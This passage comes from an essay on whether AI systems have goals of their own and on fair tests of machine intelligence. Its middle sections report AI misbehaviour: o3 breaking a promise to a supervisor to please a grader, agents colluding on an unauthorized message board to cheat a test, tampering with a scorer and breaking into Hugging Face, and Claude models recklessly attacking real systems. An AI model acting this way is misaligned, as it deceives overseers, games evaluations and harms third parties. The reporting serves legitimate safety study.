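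Looking inside a system may not settle whether it pursues a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can do the same job in many different ways. The experiment shows that networks don't all share a simple code for goals, but a particular network could still have a state that guides it. The maze probes read the activity of one network at work, which is easier than comparing the weights of hundreds.

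They also cite a 2024 study of mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task without needing a separate representation of the goal. If AI agents work similarly, researchers who look for a stored representation of the goal may be looking for the wrong thing. That counts against a narrow version of the second account, but a state that tracks progress and keeps the animal on course still guides action.

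Someone who accepts Dennett's view can concede much of the rest, because Dennett never claimed that goals were more than useful patterns. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may help in practice if researchers are open about their assumptions. If they are right that goals are never objective, that is as true of mice and people as of language models, so the objection does not support the claim that AI systems in particular lack goals. A critic who wants to single out AI systems needs to identify a difference between the maze agent and the mouse, and an obvious one is that a person wrote the agent's goal into its prompt.

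## Goals: whether they are the system's own

The best remaining argument that AI systems lack goals of their own is that people supply the goals. An agent may plan, fetch keys and recover from mistakes, but it does so only to fulfil a person's request, and it does nothing without one. On this view it is like a satnav, which can find a clever route but has no interest in the destination.

Chen and colleagues argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. They accept that models don't form independent goals, but think a system can be intelligent without them.

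The concession is narrower than it sounds. A soldier ordered to take a hill didn't choose that goal, but he has it until he takes the hill or the orders change. So someone can have a goal without freely choosing it, though the goal may have to be freely chosen to be their own.

The word "goal" also covers several different things. If a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, booking that flight is a supplied goal. If the agent decides to check whether the user's passport has expired, that is a subgoal it chose, though only for the sake of the trip. The agent might also tend to report that a booking is complete before the airline has confirmed it, because reports of success earned high scores in training. That is a learned tendency, which nobody asked for and which will probably appear in other tasks. If an agent favoured trains over planes in holiday plans, school essays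 and office budgets, even when this made its work worse, it would have a stable preference.

Agents clearly choose subgoals, as the maze agent did when it fetched the key to a locked door. But an agent normally drops a subgoal when it no longer has the main goal, so choosing one is weak evidence of independence. The maze agent also habitually picked up keys it didn't need, which looks more like a learned tendency than a subgoal. It is harder to tell whether any such tendency amounts to wanting something.

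### The model and the character

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), split the question of whether a model has beliefs and desires into two parts. The first is whether it has internal representations of the world, and they argue that it meets key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. The second is whether it has robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive. Goals depend heavily on the second part, because something can represent the world without wanting anything, as a map does.

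*What Does ChatGPT Want?*, by Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, applies interpretationism, which attributes to a system the desires that best explain its behaviour. A desire to predict the next token explains a base model's behaviour well but an assistant's poorly. Many web pages that begin with a request for something dangerous go on to supply it, yet the assistant usually refuses. A desire to help people without causing harm explains both the refusals and the ordinary answers. If it explains the assistant's behaviour across enough situations, an interpretationist should accept that the assistant has that desire, even though its developers put it there.

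The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks it is better to say that the model plays a character. In a 2023 article, he and two colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it and then names it. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind throughout. Shanahan would similarly treat a chatbot's statement that it wants to survive as a line that suits a familiar character from fiction.

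The role-play account describes base models well, because the same base model will continue a saint's diary or a murderer's confession. It is less convincing for an assistant that developers have trained to be much the same character in nearly every conversation. An actor playing Hamlet has goals apart from Hamlet's, but Shanahan doesn't think the model has a hidden agenda behind its character. If he is right, only the character's goals could explain what the system does. He and his colleagues also point out that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role.

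*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* concludes that training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would do it. If reinforcement learning only picked out one of the human-like characters in the training text, the model's written reasoning should stay broadly human-like. Under enough training pressure, however, that reasoning can become harder to read and a less faithful guide to what the model is doing. Unreadable reasoning is only suggestive evidence, since doctors' notes are often unreadable too, but it is a reason to look for tendencies that come from the training itself.

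### Holidays, bicycles and mugs

One way to look for stable preferences is to offer a model many pairs of outcomes and make it choose. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), then tested whether a single utility function could account for the choices. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the chooser likes better. In a simple version,

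chance of choosing x over y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(U(x) − U(y)))

where U(x) and U(y) are the two numbers. Suppose a model picks a bicycle over a mug 73% of the time and a holiday over a bicycle 73% of the time. The formula then puts each item one point above the next, and predicts that the model will pick the holiday over the mug 88% of the time. If it usually picks the mug, its preferences go round in a circle and no set of numbers will fit them well.

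Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of more capable models fitted a utility function better. They concluded that these models have their own value systems, which emerge without anyone programming them, and aren't just repeating opinions.

The fit is evidence of order, but order doesn't show that a system wants anything, since a shop's price list is also perfectly orderly. A model could learn from human writing that people like holidays more than mugs, and reproduce that ranking without caring about either.

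The choices also depend on how researchers present them. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' expressed preferences were unstable across formats, and that small changes in method could change a study's conclusion. In an invented example, a model chooses between a holiday and a mug. It picks the holiday 95% of the time when the holiday is listed first and 45% when it is listed second. The average is 70%, which looks like a clear preference for the holiday, yet the model picks the mug 55% of the time when the mug is listed first. Averaging the two orders removes the effect of position, but it can't remove the effect of a phrase that appears in every question. A forced choice also prevents a model from indicating that it has no preference.

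Human answers depend on wording too. Americans support spending on "assistance to the poor" much more than spending on "welfare", but they still have views about poverty. Sensitivity to wording therefore can't show that models have no preferences at all. It does make a survey poor evidence of a preference stable enough to guide an agent's actions across many situations. Better evidence would come from agents that give something up to get what they supposedly prefer.

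Some of these values have traceable origins. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, follows an open model, Olmo 3, through its later training. Values related to safety became stronger while the model learned from example answers, then weaker while it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers could partly predict these later changes from the training data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between prediction and result. "Emergent" is therefore a slightly misleading word, at least for this model, because the cause was in the training data even though nobody decided to weaken those values.

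### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt. A model can earn high scores by trying to do what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards. These approaches lead to different behavior only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an older system that earned its reward by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, but had learned to run to the right.

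The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If the model cares more about the grader than about users, each copy should write code in the style it believes the grader likes.

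Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe it, or might recognize a test and choose the answer that looked best. The researchers also set two authorities against each other because, in early trials that described only one, models guessed that the others agreed with it. One model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership would want it to obey the law.

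They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most cases, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

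Quotation marks are harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then could finish the job only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| Stage of o3's training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
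| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The model's beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The late version could be very honest, but mainly when it believed honesty would score well. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, considered how its work would be graded, and broke the promise.

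This is the strongest evidence here against the claim that a model only has the goals people give it. The supervisor had asked for a promise and the model believed its developers wanted it kept, yet the model followed the grader instead. A critic can answer that people built the grader too, but OpenAI built it to measure good work. A student who has learned to care only about marks likewise has a different goal from the one the school intended.

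The study doesn't establish what kind of goal this is. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. They also attribute reward-seeking to a model only in a particular kind of situation, which falls short of a stable preference across contexts. Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking, either. When vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after that training, the effect did not appear. One attempt on one open model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the details of training matter.

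### Why a habit spreads

A behaviour can spread through training without anyone intending it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict which behaviours will do so. For a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task, the report gives the change in a behaviour's weight after each batch as

change = c × π × A

Here π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, A is how far those attempts score above the average, and c depends on the training set-up. A behaviour that never occurs can't spread, however well it would have scored. Behaviour before reinforcement learning therefore predicts much about behaviour afterwards, but the report found that a behaviour's frequency can also change dramatically during training.

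The formula helps to explain why the range of training tasks might matter. Suppose a model uses a trick in 10% of its attempts at the only kind of task where the trick works, and uses a general strategy of working out what the grader wants in 1% of its attempts at every kind of task. Both have an A of 1. If training consists only of the trick's kind of task, the trick gains 0.10c per batch and the strategy gains 0.01c, so the trick spreads ten times as fast. If the same amount of training is spread over 100 kinds of task, the trick comes up in one batch in 100 and gains 0.001c per batch on average, while the strategy still gains 0.01c and so spreads ten times as fast as the trick.

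*Physics of RL* reaches this hypothesis with a more careful toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it was very rare at the start. A toy model can't show that this happens in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a way to find out by breaking down changes in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause them. The researchers have tested the method on several models and training set-ups. If the hypothesis is right, developers who widen the range of tasks to make a model more capable may also be teaching it to care about its grader.

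None of this requires the model to want anything at the outset, because selection favours whatever scores well, as in evolution. But evolution produced animals that want food, so explaining a model's behaviour by selection doesn't show that the model has no goals.

### Agents that entered real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack computer systems when they broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behavior. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to be working alone used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

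The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They already had a general way to cheat, but mistakenly believed the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated. Some joined to find solutions to particular tasks, or to get resources the group could share. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

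OpenAI gave the agents the goal of solving the test's tasks. The agents themselves chose the subgoal of attacking Hugging Face, which was surprising because it took them well outside the test. The effort they put into the scorer looks like the learned tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured, although these agents ran on different models and nobody has traced their behaviour to a particular part of their training. An agent with no special interest in the scorer could also decide through reasoning to focus on it, because it couldn't solve its task honestly.

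That simple explanation doesn't easily account for the agents that deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for what they called the "collective". An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would have no reason to do this. These agents may have come to treat the group's success as their goal, or they may have learned a tendency to cooperate with whoever asked. Either would go beyond the assigned task. But the investigation mainly covered one week and one test, so it can't show that the agents would have been as loyal elsewhere. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

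Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which Claude attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

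The company reran the models from points in the middle of the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made this model much less likely to continue.

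Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It found no evidence that they had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to avoid oversight. In Anthropic's account, the models were given a goal, formed harmful subgoals and had a learned tendency to keep going. Anthropic did not report the interest in the scorer or the group effort that stood out at OpenAI. However, Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

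The tendency to keep going seems to vary between models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Nobody had given the models recklessness as a goal in any of these tests. But recklessness is a way of pursuing goals, and the goals themselves may be ordinary. Neither company's incidents provide good evidence that agents brought a stable preference, such as a wish for freedom or power, to every task.

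Anthropic's change of mind also affects how much weight to give METR's finding about motive, since that finding also came from the agents' written reasoning. The agents' actions support it, because they built tools to study the scorer and some sacrificed their own runs to do so. A stronger test would be to rerun the agents with a scorer they knew they couldn't influence and see whether they still joined the attack.

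### Do people choose their own goals?

A common reply is that human goals also come from outside. Evolution made people hungry, parents make them do their homework, and advertisers make them want new phones. If goals that came from outside didn't count as one's own, nobody would have goals of their own.

The reply defeats the simplest form of the argument. A critic can make a stronger case by dropping the claim about origins and arguing that people can endorse or reject a goal once they have it. A woman who studied medicine because her parents insisted may later decide that she loves the work, or she may leave. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about addicts. Someone who craves a drug and wishes they didn't differs from someone who is glad of the craving, even if both cravings have the same cause.

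Models can do part of this. The internal research model in one of Anthropic's incidents admitted, when questioned, that its reasoning had been biased. It had also stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the target was real, although in most reruns it went on attacking. Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical but then took part in it in a simulated business. People are inconsistent in this way too, and many smokers disapprove of smoking, but a smoker can spend a year learning not to want cigarettes. A model whose weights stay fixed can resolve to change and leave itself a note, but only its developers can lastingly alter the tendency.

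This is a real lack of autonomy, and it is a good reason to deny that today's models govern their own goals as adults do, but not to deny that they have goals. A dog wants its dinner without considering whether it should, and toddlers have definite goals that they can't yet examine or revise.

The critic is also right that an assistant accepts goals easily. A person who took up whatever the last speaker suggested would hardly seem to have goals of their own. But assistants do refuse some requests, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with one of the research problems in TasteVal. A lawyer who will argue for either side still has standards about what to do for a client, and refusals suggest that a model has something similar, though its developers trained it to refuse.

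What a person does with a free afternoon shows more about their own goals than what they do at work. Researchers could give many copies of an agent time, tools and money but no task, and vary the instructions and surroundings. If the copies kept returning to the same pursuit, even when it meant giving up something they could otherwise have used, that would be much better evidence of a stable preference than a survey. The pursuit would still have come from training, but people's own interests, such as gardening, also have causes.

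## When it is fair to change the test

People once treated chess as a good test of whether a machine could think. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force, and people stopped treating chess as such a test. This is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop seeing an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually quoted as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an "odd paradox" that AI's successes become ordinary software, while AI researchers are left with only the problems they haven't solved.

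It is fair to change a test when it turns out to measure less than people thought. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superb chess and do nothing else, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general ability. But someone who had said that no machine could ever beat the world champion could not fairly pretend to have meant something else.

A change of test is fair only if there is a reason for it, such as an explanation of how a system could pass the old test without having the ability. The reason should also apply to people. If skill at chess is weak evidence of a machine's political judgement, it may also be weak evidence of a grandmaster's. It helps if critics give the reason before a machine passes, as many philosophers did with the Turing test. Others openly revise the test afterwards. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* proposing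 that we stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neuroscientist, uses the name "mimicry trap" for scepticism that no evidence could change. Someone in the trap has decided in advance that a certain kind of being can't have an ability. When the being does something that would normally count as evidence of the ability, they dismiss it as imitation.

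Gilestro's most disturbing example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of accomplished poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had written the poems, because printers didn't believe an African woman could have. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro thinks no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. The comparison with AI concerns this pattern of reasoning, not the wrong done to her.

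To detect the trap, Gilestro proposes seven questions. A bad answer to any of the first three is decisive. The other four can have innocent answers, so they count only when bad answers form a pattern. Here are two invented claims to try them on:

- *Understanding:* "Language models never understand anything. They are programs, and a program can only imitate the people it learned from."
- *Dishwashers:* "Today's AI can't adapt its own advice to an unfamiliar appliance. I will withdraw this if a system that watches through a camera and tells a helper what to do repairs as many of 50 unfamiliar dishwashers as amateurs do."

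Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, imagines a chatbot telling someone to press the red button on a broken dishwasher that turns out to have two red buttons (Antipov, 2026, *А ИИ вообще разумен?*).

| Question | Understanding | Dishwashers |
|---|---|---|
| *Decisive* | | |
| What evidence would change your mind? | None | Enough repairs |
| Is the missing quality unobservable? | Yes | No |
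| Does the conclusion follow just from what the system is? | Yes, it is a program | No, another program might pass |
| *Need a pattern* | | |
| Would you apply the standard to people? | No, people also learn by imitation | Yes, amateurs take the same test |
| Did the criteria change after a system met them? | Unclear from one statement | No, the number is fixed |
| Is the objection to how the system works, not what it does? | Yes | No |
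| Does having learned from others disqualify it? | Yes | No |

The understanding claim fails and the dishwasher claim passes. Passing means that the sceptic has said what would count as being wrong. A claim can pass and still be false, as the dishwasher claim would be if a system repaired 45 of the 50 tomorrow.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why the missing quality has to make some observable difference:

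odds after = odds before × P(result if the quality is present) ÷ P(result if it is absent)

Suppose a sceptic puts the odds that a model understands arithmetic at 1 to 99. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a model that understands would pass a new test 90% of the time and one that doesn't would pass 30% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 3. After five independent passes they are 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%. But if "real" understanding makes no difference to any test result, the two pass rates are always equal and the odds stay at 1 to 99 however many tests the model passes.

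The decisive questions are too strict for some philosophical claims. Butlin and Viebahn hold that assertion requires a speaker whom others can sanction. No experiment could refute this view, but they argue for it, and a critic can answer with a counterexample such as a toddler. Gilestro partly allows for such claims. He accuses the philosopher Luciano Floridi of defining intelligence so that language models can't have it, but would withdraw the charge if Floridi supplied independent criteria that evidence could bear on. It seems fairer to require an argument for any claim that no evidence could change, and not to count "it's only a program" as an argument.

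Believers have also stopped letting evidence change their minds if they take every success as proof of understanding and excuse every failure because children make mistakes too.

### Good reasons to doubt a good result

Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers, answering by tapping a hoof. An investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine, and he could perform even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Pfungst made these changes himself, even when he tried not to.

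Pfungst kept the same standard for arithmetic and showed that Hans had never met it. AI has had similar cases. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell recalls a system that answered questions about scientific diagrams, and could still answer them when researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave away the answers. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network that judged photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions.

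Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is another good reason for doubt. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The sharp drop at that date strongly suggests that the model had seen the earlier problems, though the later ones could have been harder.

If a model may have seen a test's answers in training, the right response is to test it again with new questions. "It must have been in the training data" is a poor objection if no test result could count against it. Gilestro points out that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text took up perhaps 30 to 100 times as much. The model can't have stored all of that text word for word, though it could easily have memorized the answers to a popular exam. Mathematicians also learn by working through problems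 like the ones they later solve.

An AI system that answers a question correctly may also fail when the question is reworded. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A solver that has learned to use every number in the problem will subtract five and get 185. According to The Yale Review, all the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* mentions a study of 11 models in which rearranging multiple-choice answers could also affect performance.

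Irrelevant details mislead people too, so a fair test gives people the reworded questions as well. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" The usual answer is pqrt. They then changed the order of the alphabet, so that if t and u swap places, for example, the answer becomes pqru. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse. That is good evidence that those models' skill was narrower than their original scores suggested, but they were older models, and saying the same of GPT-6.2 Astra would require running the test on it.

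### Borrowing methods from research on babies and animals

Like people who test AI, psychologists who study babies and animals have subjects that can't reliably explain what they are doing. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell recommends borrowing the psychologists' methods. She wants AI researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test rival explanations, vary the questions, and find out how a system gets its answers. She also wants them to distinguish what a system can do from how it performs on a test, and to study its failures.

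Her example of testing rival explanations is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet show. A wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill. In one scene a shape pushed it up, and in another a different shape pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, which suggested that even six-month-olds prefer kind behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, after the unhelpful shape had pushed it down, the babies preferred that shape instead. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies chose the two shapes equally often. The original study's lead author objected in 2015 that the new puppet show had made the circle's goal harder to see. In 2024, 37 laboratories that had repeated the original experiment with many more babies reported no significant preference for the helper.

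Few results in AI get 17 years of scrutiny, partly because a model may be out of date before anyone repeats the experiment. Researchers can still reuse the questions and controls on its successor.

Mitchell's group tested OpenAI's o3 and models from Anthropic and Google on simple versions of Chollet's grid puzzles, asking for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. Some of the models' other rules depended on the numbers that stood for colours, which people never saw. A rule like that can fit all the examples and still fail on a new puzzle, so the models' grid scores probably overstated how well they had grasped the ideas.

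When the researchers gave the models pictures, the scores understated the models' ability instead. The models scored badly, but sometimes they stated the right rule and only got the size of the grid wrong. Psychologists have had the same problem when testing babies. Jean Piaget thought that young babies didn't know a hidden toy still existed, because they didn't search for it. Later researchers argued that the babies knew, but couldn't remember the toy for long enough or coordinate the movements to reach it. So it can be as fair to change a test after a machine fails it as after a machine passes it.

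### Crediting too little and too much

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" in 1999 for refusing in advance to credit animals with humanlike abilities. Gilestro, who studies insects, gives the example of bumblebees that watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. When their turn came, they improved on the demonstration by rolling the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen moved. Gilestro says sceptics still attribute such behaviour to simple reflexes.

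Only part of De Waal's case for animals applies to AI. He argued that when two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. Language models aren't related to us, and developers trained them on human writing, which is another explanation for why they sound like us. The advice not to decide before looking still applies.

The opposite mistake is the ELIZA effect, in which people think a program understands language because it produces it fluently. If someone typed "You hate me", ELIZA could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, expected nobody who saw its rules to think it understood anything. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychologists hoped to use it to make therapy more widely available.

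Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, offers a good explanation of why readers feel that somebody is behind a program's text. Words don't carry their whole meaning, so to understand a message people have to work out what the writer knew and was trying to convey, and they imagine a mind behind the text. They do this automatically, even when a program produced it. The feeling that somebody is there is therefore weak evidence that the program understands, because it would be equally strong if the program didn't. Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that politicians are making policy around descriptions of AI as devious and scheming.

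People can overrate human abilities and underrate those of machines at the same time. Gilestro cites a 2025 study in which six language models judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with experts 85% to 97% of the time, while ordinary people did no better than chance. The study described the models' performance as an illusion of knowledge and the people's as a different method. It would be fair to object that the models may only have absorbed the outlets' reputations from their training text. Testing them on new outlets would show whether they had.

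### What "artificial intelligence" refers to

Bender argues that all these disputes start from a bad label. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a grant proposal in 1955. He and his colleagues wanted a name that would tie together very different problems, appeal to funders and set their work apart from a rival field, cybernetics. Today the term covers programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, transcribe speech, recommend films, match faces and write text. Bender says these are separate systems built for different purposes, and that the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything. Companies can then use the impression a chatbot makes to sell unrelated products.

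This is a serious objection to the common practice of combining results from different systems. AlphaGo found move 37, V-JEPA detected physically impossible videos, and Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme, but no one system did all three, so together they don't show that "AI" has intuition, a sense of physics and creativity. People who deny that AI has such abilities face the same problem, since "AI has no goals" can't be a single discovery about both a face-matching program and an agent that broke into Hugging Face.

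Bender also distinguishes three things researchers mean when they say that AI generalizes. They may mean that a system works on new examples of the task it learned, that one training method suits many tasks (although each resulting system does only one), or that a system learns as flexibly as a person. People often mistake evidence of either of the first two for evidence of the third.

Her argument is weaker against individual systems. A term can group unlike things, as "weed" does, and each of those things can still have real properties. One language model can draft a contract, repair a program and learn an unfamiliar game, so it is hard to call it a collection of separate machines. Bender could reply that the model only produces plausible text and that readers supply the rest, but a repaired program runs whether or not anybody reads it. The best response to her criticism is to name the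 system and the ability being discussed. This is also consistent with Gopnik's view, since she told interviewers that she doubts there is a single ability called intelligence.

Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, complains that most of the experts in the same set of interviews called human and machine intelligence fundamentally different without explaining the difference. Downes suspects that they don't know what it is, since nobody can say exactly how people attach meaning to words. That is a fair challenge to anyone who is certain of the difference, but it doesn't support Downes's own view that the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same.

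### "Just predicting the next word"

Perhaps the most common reason for dismissing a language model's achievements is that it is just predicting the next word. Cappelen and Dever call this reasoning the "Just an X" fallacy. Gilestro points out that brain cells only pass on electrical and chemical signals, yet nobody concludes that brains can't reason. The comparison shows that the inference is bad, but it doesn't show that language models reason.

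A lower-level description rules out a higher-level one only if it shows that something the higher-level claim requires is missing. "Hans was reading faces" rules out "Hans was doing sums", because a horse that could do sums wouldn't need to see the questioner. ELIZA's rules show that it hadn't worked out why someone was unhappy, because none of them does anything like that. But "electric charges are moving through the chip" doesn't rule out "the calculator is adding", because it explains how the calculator adds.

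Saying that a system "predicts the next word" doesn't explain how it does so. If a text ends with "347 × 892 =", a system might predict the right continuation, 309,524, because the answer was in its training data or because it multiplied the numbers. To find out which, researchers would have to try new numbers or look inside the system.

A more careful sceptic might say that prediction fully explains everything a model does, which leaves nothing for understanding to explain. Cappelen and Dever think this begs the question. If "everything" includes understanding the questions a model is asked, the sceptic has admitted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't. But the sceptic could avoid this objection by meaning only the text a model produces, which both sides can describe in the same way. Still, nobody has yet explained most of that text in detail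 from the arithmetic inside a model. Even a complete explanation wouldn't settle the matter, because a calculator adds even though we can explain completely how it works.

Lin (2026) accepts in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that next-word prediction accurately describes the mechanism, but not the whole system. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. GeneGPT was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens were database requests, and the answers became part of its input.
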